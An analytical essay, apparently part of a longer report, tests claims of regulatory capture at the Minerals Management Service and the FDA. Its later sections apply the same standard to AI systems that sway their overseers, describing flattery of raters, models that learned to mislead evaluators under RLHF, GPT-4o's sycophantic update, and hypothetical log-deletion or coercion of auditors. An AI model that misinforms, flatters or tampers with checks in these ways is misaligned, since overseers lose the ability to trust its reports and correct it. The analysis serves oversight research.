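After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the Minerals Management Service had "operated as a rubber stamp for BP" and called it a striking example of regulatory capture. This is a claim of corrosive capture, since he meant that the agency had failed to restrain the oil companies.

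The misconduct went beyond the improper contacts that the inspector general had reported. According to a *New York Times* headline from May 2010, which Carpenter and Moss cite, a department investigation found "fraternizing, porn and drugs" at the agency's Louisiana office. Pornography and drugs are evidence of poor discipline, but have no obvious connection to the rules for drilling. Friendships between inspectors and oil company employees are more relevant, because an inspector may not want to penalise a friend. According to another headline from the same month, the agency deferred to the industry on rig safety. Such deference concerns policy directly, but an agency without its own engineers might have deferred to the companies even without improper friendships.

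Because of the agency's double mandate, a critic has to decide how to weigh oil production against the risk of a spill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stricter inspections would cost $200 million a year and a major spill would cost $40 billion. If the inspections cut the annual chance of a major spill from 2 percent to 1 percent, they would prevent $400 million of expected damage a year and be well worth the cost. If they cut it only to 1.75 percent, they would prevent $100 million a year and not be worth it. One disaster cannot establish that the earlier rules were too weak, because even a sensible policy leaves some chance of a spill.

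To show a shift, an investigator could compare inspectors who had accepted hospitality with colleagues who inspected the same rigs. If the first group recorded far fewer violations, and later accidents showed that they had missed real dangers, the friendships probably weakened enforcement. The investigator would then need evidence of why the companies had offered the hospitality.

The main rival explanation, from Carrigan, is that voters and legislators wanted oil production. He accepts that special interests also influenced the agency, but if he is right, officials who had never met an oil executive might still have put production first.

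A critic could reply that the oil companies had shaped the legislators' instructions. That would be capture in law, and the critic would have to show that legislators favoured drilling because of what the companies did, and not only because many of their voters wanted jobs and cheap fuel. The inspectors' conduct in Louisiana is almost no evidence either way.

Misconduct occurred, but there is no reliable estimate of how much the industry influenced policy or how much harm that influence caused. Capture remains possible, but given the political support for drilling, we can be moderately confident that it was not the only reason the agency was lenient.

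Gordon and Hafer's study of mine safety shows how a researcher can separate some of these influences. It examined how the Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to mining accidents, allowed for the possibility that the people involved were acting strategically, and found that political appointees affected enforcement. Moss and Carpenter report that public attention to mine safety also mattered, in ways that the industry's influence could not explain. Gordon and Hafer's study does not rule out that mining companies also affected enforcement or helped elect a sympathetic president.

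### Drug review at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, so a single decision can be worth a fortune. A chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book says that a regulator with this kind of power looks, at first sight, like as plausible a case of capture as any. The drug industry supplies a global market worth almost $1 trillion a year.

Many critics date the problem to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews and the FDA in return decides on applications by a deadline. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, the deadline was originally 12 months for a standard review and 6 for a priority review, and Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997. Critics argued that the fees would make the agency depend too much on the companies. This is a claim of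 corrosive capture, in which the FDA still reviews every drug but with less care than the public needs.

Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They collected approval times for all new active ingredients the FDA reviewed from 1950 to 2004 and looked at how the timing changed after the 1992 law. They then checked which drugs had safety problems after approval, meaning that the drug left the market, lost one of its dosage forms or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind of warning on an American drug label.

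After the law passed, approvals began to bunch in the two months before the deadline, which they had not done in the previous four decades. Between 1993 and 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to receive approval in those two months as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after the deadline. Drugs approved just before the deadline also had more problems than drugs approved at other times:

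| Problem after approval | How much more common among drugs approved just before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market | 3 times |
| Loss of at least one dosage form | 2 times |
| Black box warning | 2 to 7 times |

The bunching is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, but it is harder to show that the deadlines made those decisions worse. Reviewers may approve the clearly safe drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the late approvals would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The researchers checked for this and found that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely to have gone to an advisory committee, to be the first of their kind, or to treat conditions that put many people in hospital. These checks make that explanation less likely, but a drug can be doubtful for reasons that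 none of them would detect. Withdrawals are also rare, so a threefold difference may depend on a small number of drugs.

The study measures only part of the public interest, because deadlines may also bring good drugs to patients sooner. Suppose they bring forward 20 drugs by six months each, and each drug saves 100 lives in that time, or 2,000 in total. If the rush also lets through two dangerous drugs that kill 500 people each, the deadlines still save 1,000 lives overall. If it lets through five such drugs, the deadlines cause 500 more deaths than they prevent. Carpenter and his colleagues' results suggest that the deadlines did some harm, but an analyst who measures the public interest by net benefit also needs an estimate of how much good the faster approvals did.

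The results are also stronger evidence about deadlines than about fees. If Congress had paid for the reviews out of taxes and kept the deadlines, reviewers would have faced the same pressure to finish. To test whether the fees themselves made reviewers lenient, a researcher could compare drugs from companies that did not have to pay with drugs from paying companies that faced the same deadlines.

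Carpenter himself thinks reviewers rush because they fear criticism, not because the agency has been captured. As a deadline approaches, investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to comment, and missing the deadline would damage the agency's reputation. He and Justin Grimmer built a mathematical model in which errors grow faster than the penalty for being late, so doubling the penalty could make the error at least four times as large. In this model, even an agency that no company has influenced would make more mistakes when the penalty goes up.

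A claim of corrosive capture would therefore need evidence about the companies. They probably wanted faster decisions, but so did many patients. An investigator would have to show, for example, that companies lobbied for the deadlines because they expected less thorough reviews, or that they withheld unfavourable data until reviewers had no time to study it. Without such evidence, capture is unproven, though the deadlines probably made some approvals less safe. Carpenter recommends hiring more reviewers, which would help whether or not the companies intended the problem.

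### Verdicts

The law that created the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Board's later decisions have separate rows because the evidence about the airlines' part in each is so different.

| Case | Shift away from the public interest | Industry action and intent | Main rival explanation | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aeronautics Act, 1938 | Yes, judged by net benefit | Yes, if the accounts of lobbying and drafting are right | Legislators already wanted less competition | Capture probable | Moderate |
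| Civil Aeronautics Board's refusals of new airlines | Yes, judged by net benefit | Not shown for particular decisions | Officials wanted to protect service to small towns | Capture possible but unproven | Moderate |
| Federal Radio Commission, 1927 | None found | None found | Every major group supported the decision | Claim of capture fails | Fairly high |
| Minerals Management Service | Possible, but nobody has measured it reliably | Improper contacts, with no proven link to policy | Voters and legislators wanted drilling | Misconduct shown, capture unproven | Moderate |
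| Food and Drug Administration's deadlines | Some harm to safety, net effect unknown | None shown | Reviewers feared criticism for being late | Capture unproven | Moderate |

The cases most often failed the part of the standard that requires evidence of action and intent. Only the 1938 law has reasonable evidence of both, and even there Congress might have acted without the airlines' help. One reason for these failures is that evidence for the other parts of the standard is much easier to get. Anyone with a list of fares could compare California with the rest of the country, and approval dates and drug withdrawals are public. What an airline said privately to a Board member, or why an oil company entertained an inspector, may be recorded only in the company's files, if at all.

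## Applying the standard to an AI system and its overseers

In those four cases, critics accused an industry, and an investigator could ask what its managers and lawyers had done. A similar accusation about artificial intelligence (AI) can mean either that a company that makes AI systems has captured the agency that regulates it, or that an AI system has itself changed the judgments of the people who train, test or approve it. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other, because a company can lobby successfully even if its AI system influences nobody, and a system can mislead its maker's testers even if the company has no influence over its regulator.

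The three-part standard applies to AI companies as it does to airlines or drug makers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider, and in 13 they mentioned advocacy, yet most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. Critics also disagree about what the companies want. Some say that leading developers favour strict rules, such as licensing, to shut out new rivals, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to regulate AI will depend on dominant companies for expertise. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) instead accuse companies and sympathetic governments of weakening the rules, and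 a majority of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or none. Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how much capture had occurred. Both accusations could be right about different companies or rules, but neither the interviews nor the articles establish what governments would have done without the companies.

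### Who oversees an AI system

The claim about AI systems needs more adapting, starting with who the overseers are. Most chat systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large collection of human writing. Developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's answers, the developer builds a model that predicts their preferences, and further training makes the system more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. The people who compare the answers are the system's first overseers, and several others follow.

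| Overseer | What they decide | How the decision affects the system |
|---|---|---|
| Raters in training | Which of two answers is better | Training changes the system to match their preferences |
| Evaluators | Whether the system has dangerous abilities or habits | The developer may retrain or hold back a version that does badly |
| The developer's safety staff | Whether to release, restrict or retrain the system | They choose which version people use, and with what limits |
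| Outside auditors | Whether the developer's claims about the system are true | The developer or a regulator may act on their report |
| Public regulators | What the law requires and whether the developer has complied | Rules and penalties may force changes, perhaps years later |

An AI system has an influence incentive if, under its training or objective, changing its overseers' judgments would raise its score. The most direct incentive is to influence raters, because their preferences become the score. Regulators' decisions normally play no part in training, so anyone who claims that a system has learned to sway regulators needs to explain how it could have learned to do so.

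One possible route is selection by the developer. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a system and releases the one that evaluators like best. If some versions happen to write in a way that makes evaluators overlook faults, the developer is more likely to release one of them, even though no step of training rewarded influencing evaluators. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar risk for recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media. A company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts such a system to increase profit may end up favouring versions that manipulate users slowly, even if each round of training rewards only immediate clicks.

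Overseers also rely on one another. An auditor may read the evaluators' report without using the system, and a regulator may read only the auditor's summary. If the system misled the evaluators, the auditor and the regulator could both reach the wrong conclusion in good faith. A critic should therefore say which overseer the system influenced directly.

### What the overseer would have judged otherwise

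To show that an AI system has captured its overseer, a critic needs a contestable account of what a sound judgment would be, just as a critic of a regulator needs a contestable model of the public interest. The account might be that the accurate answer should win, for a rater comparing answers to a medical question, or a published safety standard, for an auditor. The critic then has to show that the overseer's judgments are further from that account, and closer to whatever raises the system's score, than they would have been without the system's influence.

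This counterfactual is hard to estimate because people change their minds anyway. An auditor who has become more lenient after six months may have grown too trusting of the system. Or they may have learned which warnings are false alarms, or have less time for each audit. The system could also have improved the auditor's judgment by pointing out a mistake in a test.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a mathematical way of describing the problem. Researchers usually model an AI system as taking a series of actions, each of which earns a reward from one fixed formula. Carroll and colleagues let the formula depend on the person's state of mind, written θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action a that takes the world from state s to state s′ is:

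R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)

The system's actions can change θ, so they can change how the person scores what the system does next.

Their example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first dislikes the theories and gives the system −100 for showing him one, but seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives it 100 for each. If doing nothing is worth 0 to the original Bob, the system's total for showing him a theory at every step depends on which Bob does the scoring:

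| Number of steps | Scored by Bob as he is at each step | Scored by Bob as he was at the start | Scored by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's score at each moment does best by converting him if it has at least three steps, because two later rewards outweigh the initial penalty. If only Bob's opinion at the end counts, one step is enough. Carroll and colleagues (2024) think standard RLHF resembles the second case, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Without special precautions, training could then favour answers that win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

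To decide whether a system has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare the way the person's state of mind develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. They call the latter the natural reward evolution. A system's policy, π (pi), influences the person if:

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>)

The left side gives the probability of each path the person's state of mind could take over H steps when the system follows its policy. The right side gives the same probabilities when the system does nothing ("noop", short for "no operation"). Comparing the two allows for changes that would have happened anyway. If 50 percent of auditors would have become more lenient within six months without the system and 70 percent do so with it, the system accounts for only the extra 20 percentage points.

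The meaning of "doing nothing" is less clear. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues asked whether the absence of a recommender system means random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The difficulty is worse for an auditor, who has nothing to judge if the system does nothing. A more useful comparison might be the same auditor judging the same work without the system's comments, although the work itself can be misleading.

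The formula also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with a demanding course of physiotherapy, which a patient hates at first and is later glad to have done, the numbers could be identical, but most people would approve of the influence. So we still need an account of sound judgment, just as someone measuring an industry's influence still needs a measure of the public interest.

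Trusting only the overseer's original judgment would preserve the overseer's original mistakes. If Bob had started as a believer, it would mean keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment should count, and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or can be so cautious that the system may do nothing. The one that is most cautious in principle allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after the influence, considers the result at least as good as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. For an overseer, this test would work better for ruling out capture than for establishing it. A change in an auditor's standards is probably not objectionable if the auditor would have welcomed it beforehand and still does afterwards. But an auditor who would have objected beforehand may have been wrong.

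### Mind, information and instrument

A system can change an overseer's verdict in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. Suppose an auditor must fail any coding system that connects to the internet without permission, and the auditor relies on a log of the system's connections.

The system might change the auditor's mind in a way that resembles cultural capture. After months of working with it, the auditor might know about every unauthorised connection but have come to think that they don't matter.

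It might instead misinform the judge. The auditor still thinks that unauthorised connections matter, but the system has falsely reported that there were none. Boeing misinformed the Aircraft Evaluation Group in a similar way. True statements can also misinform. Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tells you about real plane crashes to stop you boarding a plane. A system could similarly report 50 tests it passed and leave out an important one it failed.

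The system might also tamper with the measuring instrument, for example by deleting the connections from the log. An automatic check then awards a pass. The auditor may never have looked at the result, in which case the system has changed nothing in the auditor's mind. The previous formula compares states of mind, so it would miss this tampering.

To tell a misinformed auditor from one whose standards have changed, an investigator could give the auditor the true list of connections. A misinformed auditor would probably reverse the verdict, while the other would not. To check the log for tampering, the investigator would compare it with a record that the system could not alter. The remedies also differ. Replacing the auditor does not repair the log, but it may be needed if the auditor no longer cares about the rule, since better information does little in that case.

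Researchers define some of these terms differently. Reward tampering usually means that a system interferes with the process that determines its reward instead of doing its task. Feedback tampering, which Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat as a form of reward tampering, means manipulating a person into giving favourable feedback. It works through that person's mind or information, though the name suggests interference with an instrument. Someone who reports "tampering" should say whether the system altered a file or influenced a person.

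Coercion is different because it changes neither the auditor's standards nor their information. An auditor might pass a system they knew to be unsafe if the system threatened to publish their private messages. Companies can threaten regulators too, and an anonymous interview might reveal what either kind of overseer really thought.

### What would count as intent

People investigating regulatory capture look for memos and minutes. For an AI system, they could look at what its training rewards, how its behaviour changes with circumstances, and any reasoning it writes out.

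An influence incentive is the counterpart of a motive. Researchers look for one by drawing a diagram with arrows from a system's decisions to the things those decisions affect, and from those things to its score. If a path runs from a decision through the rater's opinion to the score, the system could benefit from changing the rater's opinion. The size of the benefit also depends on the period over which training counts rewards. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove, for a simple class of cases, that if a permanent change in a person's state of mind raises the long-run average score, a system that maximises the person's score at each moment will have an incentive to cause that change once the period is long enough. A shorter period can remove the incentive for slow influence but leave or create an incentive for quick tricks such as clickbait.

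But a system may not act on its incentives. It may have had too little training, or it may have learned a different strategy that scored well enough. Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that a system can also manipulate without an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative language by imitating novels and other human writing. So an analyst who studied only the score could accuse a harmless system or miss a manipulative one.

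*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by asking what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. By contrast, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have had just as much reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

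Suppose raters approve a system's flattering answers 80 percent of the time and its plain answers 60 percent of the time. Each approval earns 100 points, and flattering answers lose 5 points for being longer. Flattery scores 75 on average and plain answers score 60. If plain answers were certain to win as much approval as flattery does, they would score 80. The condition for intent is:

score of the chosen action ≤ score of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

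Here 75 is less than 80, so a system that chose flattery to maximise its score intended to win approval.

Nobody can observe a system's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which an investigator guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

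The test can also show that a system did not intend what its training rewarded. In a video game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. A language model trained to win approval could likewise learn to sound confident without aiming at approval. Its confidence would still mislead raters, but guaranteeing their approval would not change its answers, so under this test it would not count as intending to win approval.

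The test can also find intent where there may be none. In another trial, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive when it translated the instructions. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may instead have changed how GPT-4 represented the request, or how it balanced helpfulness against avoiding harm. The same problem could arise with overseers, because a message that guarantees approval might change a system's answers just by making the conversation look unusual.

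Finally, many systems can print a chain of reasoning before they answer, which is the closest equivalent to a company memo written before a decision. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of getting a user to say "banana", told it that the user would first have to say "monkey", and asked for its reasoning. It printed a plan to get the user to say "monkey" first, and its messages followed the plan. But the researchers had supplied the goal and asked for the plan, so the text is evidence that GPT-4 could plan how to influence a user, not that it would do so unprompted.

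A system's printed reasoning would not show any influence it had learned to exert out of habit, since there might be no plan to print. It might also leave out what produced the answer. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that even if researchers could inspect a system's internal calculations, they might not recognise a plan to influence a person, because the system might not use the same concepts as we do.

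These methods have different weaknesses, so they are more convincing together. For example, an investigator might find that training rewarded approval, that the system stopped flattering raters once approval was certain, and that its printed reasoning mentioned what raters like to hear.

### Influence and manipulation

People often describe the worry about AI systems and their overseers as a worry about manipulation, which is narrower than influence. Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive and intent correspond to an industry's motive and intent, and harm to a shift away from the public interest. Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, has no counterpart in the three-part standard, since an industry can capture a regulator by lobbying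 in public.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their terms, influence that people know about is persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. But an evaluator might know that a confident tone tends to sway them and be swayed anyway, which would matter for oversight even if nobody called it manipulation. Overseers' awareness is also hard to measure, because asking them whether a system changed their behaviour may encourage them to say yes.

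*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the European Union's proposed ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. It accepted covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warned against tying the two too closely. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), by contrast, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from them, and measures the effect by the change in the person's beliefs. This definition works well when researchers have given a system a secret objective, because they know what it is. It is harder to apply to an ordinary system that picked up its habits in training, since nobody may know whether it has an objective. Raters also know that developers train systems to win raters' approval, so that objective is not hidden from them.

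A change in belief may not be harmful. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. A rater who enjoyed some flattery may be no worse off. The people harmed are the users who later receive flattering but inaccurate answers, just as regulatory capture harms the public more than the regulator. Definitions that consider only the person being influenced would miss this harm.

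### Weak, strong and corrosive influence

Oversight can be worth having even when a system has distorted it. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for engineers to review the code that an AI system writes. The code contains 40 serious flaws a month, and each flaw that the reviewers catch saves the company $10,000. If the system did not influence the reviewers, they would catch 30 flaws a month, for a net monthly benefit of $200,000.

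If the system's reassuring explanations lead the reviewers to catch only 18 flaws, the net benefit falls to $80,000 a month. This corresponds to weak capture, and the company should try to improve the reviews. If the reviewers catch only 8, the company loses $20,000 a month and would be better off with no review, which corresponds to strong capture.

Less dramatic influence can still be strong if people trust the result too much. Suppose the company had a cheap automatic test that would catch 25 of the flaws, but dropped it because it trusted its reviewers. If the reviewers catch 18, the company is less safe than it would have been with the test alone. A public regulator that relied on a distorted safety evaluation could make the same mistake by letting a developer skip other precautions.

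These reviewers have also become less strict, which is the counterpart of corrosive capture. They might ask fewer questions, accept weaker evidence or stop reading the code. Entry-barrier capture has no equally clear counterpart, although raters who are used to one system's style might mark down accurate answers from a system that writes differently.

### Where the comparison with industry fails

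An investigator can usually work out what an industry would gain from a decision by looking at its profits, but an AI system has no profits. The nearest substitute is the score its training rewarded, though the CoinRun agent showed that a system may pursue something other than what earned it points. The system's developer does have profits, and may benefit when the system impresses auditors. If managers knew that the system was misleading auditors and released it for that reason, the case would be ordinary capture or deception by a company, with the system as its tool. Carroll and colleagues (2023) insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe even when they did not intend them to manipulate anyone.

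Copies of an AI system also tend to act alike. A thousand copies can all have the same misleading habit, whereas forty companies that lobby an agency may disagree, and one of their employees may leak a memo. If 1,000 raters each make random errors of about 10 points, their average will typically be off by only about 0.3 points. But if a turn of phrase the copies share leads every rater to give 5 points too many, the average will still be 5 points too high, no matter how many raters the developer hires. Agreement among the copies also adds little evidence, because they can all make the same error.

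This similarity also helps investigators. Researchers can give copies of a system the same task under different conditions and compare the overseers' judgments, whereas nobody can rerun the Civil Aeronautics Board's decisions without the airlines. But the overseers will remember cases they have already judged, so each condition needs different people or different cases.

The biggest difference concerns intent. Training may select for influence that neither the developer nor the system intended, because answers that swayed raters scored well. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not count this as capture. The best reason for that requirement is that "capture" accuses a company of wrongdoing, and this reason is much weaker when the accused is an AI system. Critics should therefore not have to prove intent before claiming that a system has shaped its overseers.

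Carroll and colleagues (2023) worry that dropping the intent requirement could make the definition too broad, so that it includes a system that did something manipulative once, by accident, while trying out different actions. The remedy is to require repetition, as Carpenter and Moss do for capture. A critic would have to show that the influence recurs across many overseers and tasks.

Intent would still be worth investigating because it helps predict what the system will do next. Training the system not to flatter raters may solve the problem if the flattery is only a habit. But if the system flatters them to win their approval, it may respond to the same training by finding another way to win it, such as hiding its mistakes.

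## What is known about AI systems influencing those who judge them

Raters are the easiest overseers to study, because a researcher can show them a language model's answers from before and after training and count the raters' mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether training on human approval made a model's answers better or only more convincing.

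### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For each question, the first model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to look at the argument and the story and decide which answer was right. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from before or after training.

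People working without a time limit had already settled the right answers to the questions and written an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, which gave the experiment a clear benchmark.

For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two programs that stood in for human raters during training. One imitated people who had judged arguments of the same kind, and the other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few ratings of code to do the same for the programming model, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

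| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitating earlier judges of the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, imitating Chatbot Arena users | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

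After the models were trained, evaluators approved between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the increase. Someone who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so the evaluators with an error rate of 58.5 percent would have done better by guessing.

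The evaluators don't seem to have become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't produced by a few gullible people. The programming result is the least secure because it depends on ten students and only narrowly reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

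Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of a stand-in for approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the harm came from what the training rewarded, not from further training in itself.

The experiment did not test whether the models intended to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues did try a detector that uses a model's internal calculations to identify faulty programs. It had been almost perfect on programs from a model deliberately trained to write faulty ones, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. There may have been no hidden plan to find, or the detector may have measured the wrong thing.

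### The faults in that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) hoped to build on the experiment, but when they examined its code, they found that the training on stories gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

The program that scored the answers received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not check the argument and could reward it for sounding plausible. The model received only the beginning of each story, fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments) out of an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to determine the answer. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

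They then switched to a newer model that could read the full stories, gave those stories to both the model and the scoring program, and had the model reason before answering. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52 percent before training to about 50 percent afterwards. In the corrected version, training on a stand-in for approval raised it from 49 to 72 percent.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the choice of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the original pattern. They lacked the computing power to find out which.

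The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that judges in earlier research also lacked access to the whole story. They replied that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. Their reply is persuasive, because a reader of the paper would have assumed that the model could see the story it was answering questions about.

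Their own work is also limited, because they corrected only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. A model that is right 72 percent of the time could still argue convincingly for its wrong answers. The programming version has a milder form of the same fault, since the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Nobody disputes that evaluators in the 2024 experiment approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. It is less clear whether ordinary training would have had this effect, or only training in which a truthful answer could hardly earn more than a false one. This distinction offers limited reassurance, because real raters also judge work they cannot check, such as a long proof or a large program. But the experiment used story questions and small models from 2023, so we cannot infer from it how often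 this happens in current systems.

Even the critics accept the general danger. One of them, Micah Carroll, led the research that produced the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Chandna and colleagues write that optimising for feedback has led systems to mislead people in practice, though the feedback in those cases came from users, not paid raters.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The clearest public example of training on users' feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* ("sycophancy" is the usual term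 for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which users' approval mattered. The first was in training, where the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

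User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers released the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

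This looks like influence passing from one overseer to another. Users who enjoyed flattery rated the model highly, and managers who may never have felt flattered themselves relied on those ratings. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so a critic can judge the company by them without inventing a standard afterwards. By those rules, releasing the update was a mistake.

The company's explanation is also unusually good evidence about what it would otherwise have decided, because the people who made the decision said what had persuaded them. But they did not say how much of the users' approval was due to flattery, and OpenAI published no figures that would show this. Users may also have liked the update's other changes, which gave the model fresher data and altered how it used its memory of past conversations.

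The release may have had other causes. OpenAI had no required test for flattery, so it could have released a flattering model even if users had been indifferent. It also benefits when people enjoy ChatGPT, so its managers may have had commercial reasons to trust the good news. The company's account contains no sign of this, but OpenAI, like Boeing in its agreement with prosecutors, had reason to describe its failure in the least damaging way. Its admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it was embarrassing.

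The account contains no evidence that GPT-4o intended to win approval. Training could have made flattery a habit, and OpenAI did not report testing what the model would do if approval were certain. The company's judgment probably shifted, though by an unknown amount, and the company reversed the shift within days.

### Persuasion of people who were not overseers

A model that has the chance to sway its overseers may not be persuasive enough to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared current models with skilled people in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

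In the first experiment, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. To help them, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them.

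| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced, in points | How much more the AI systems produced |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. In the final experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children, so the effect extends beyond questionnaire answers.

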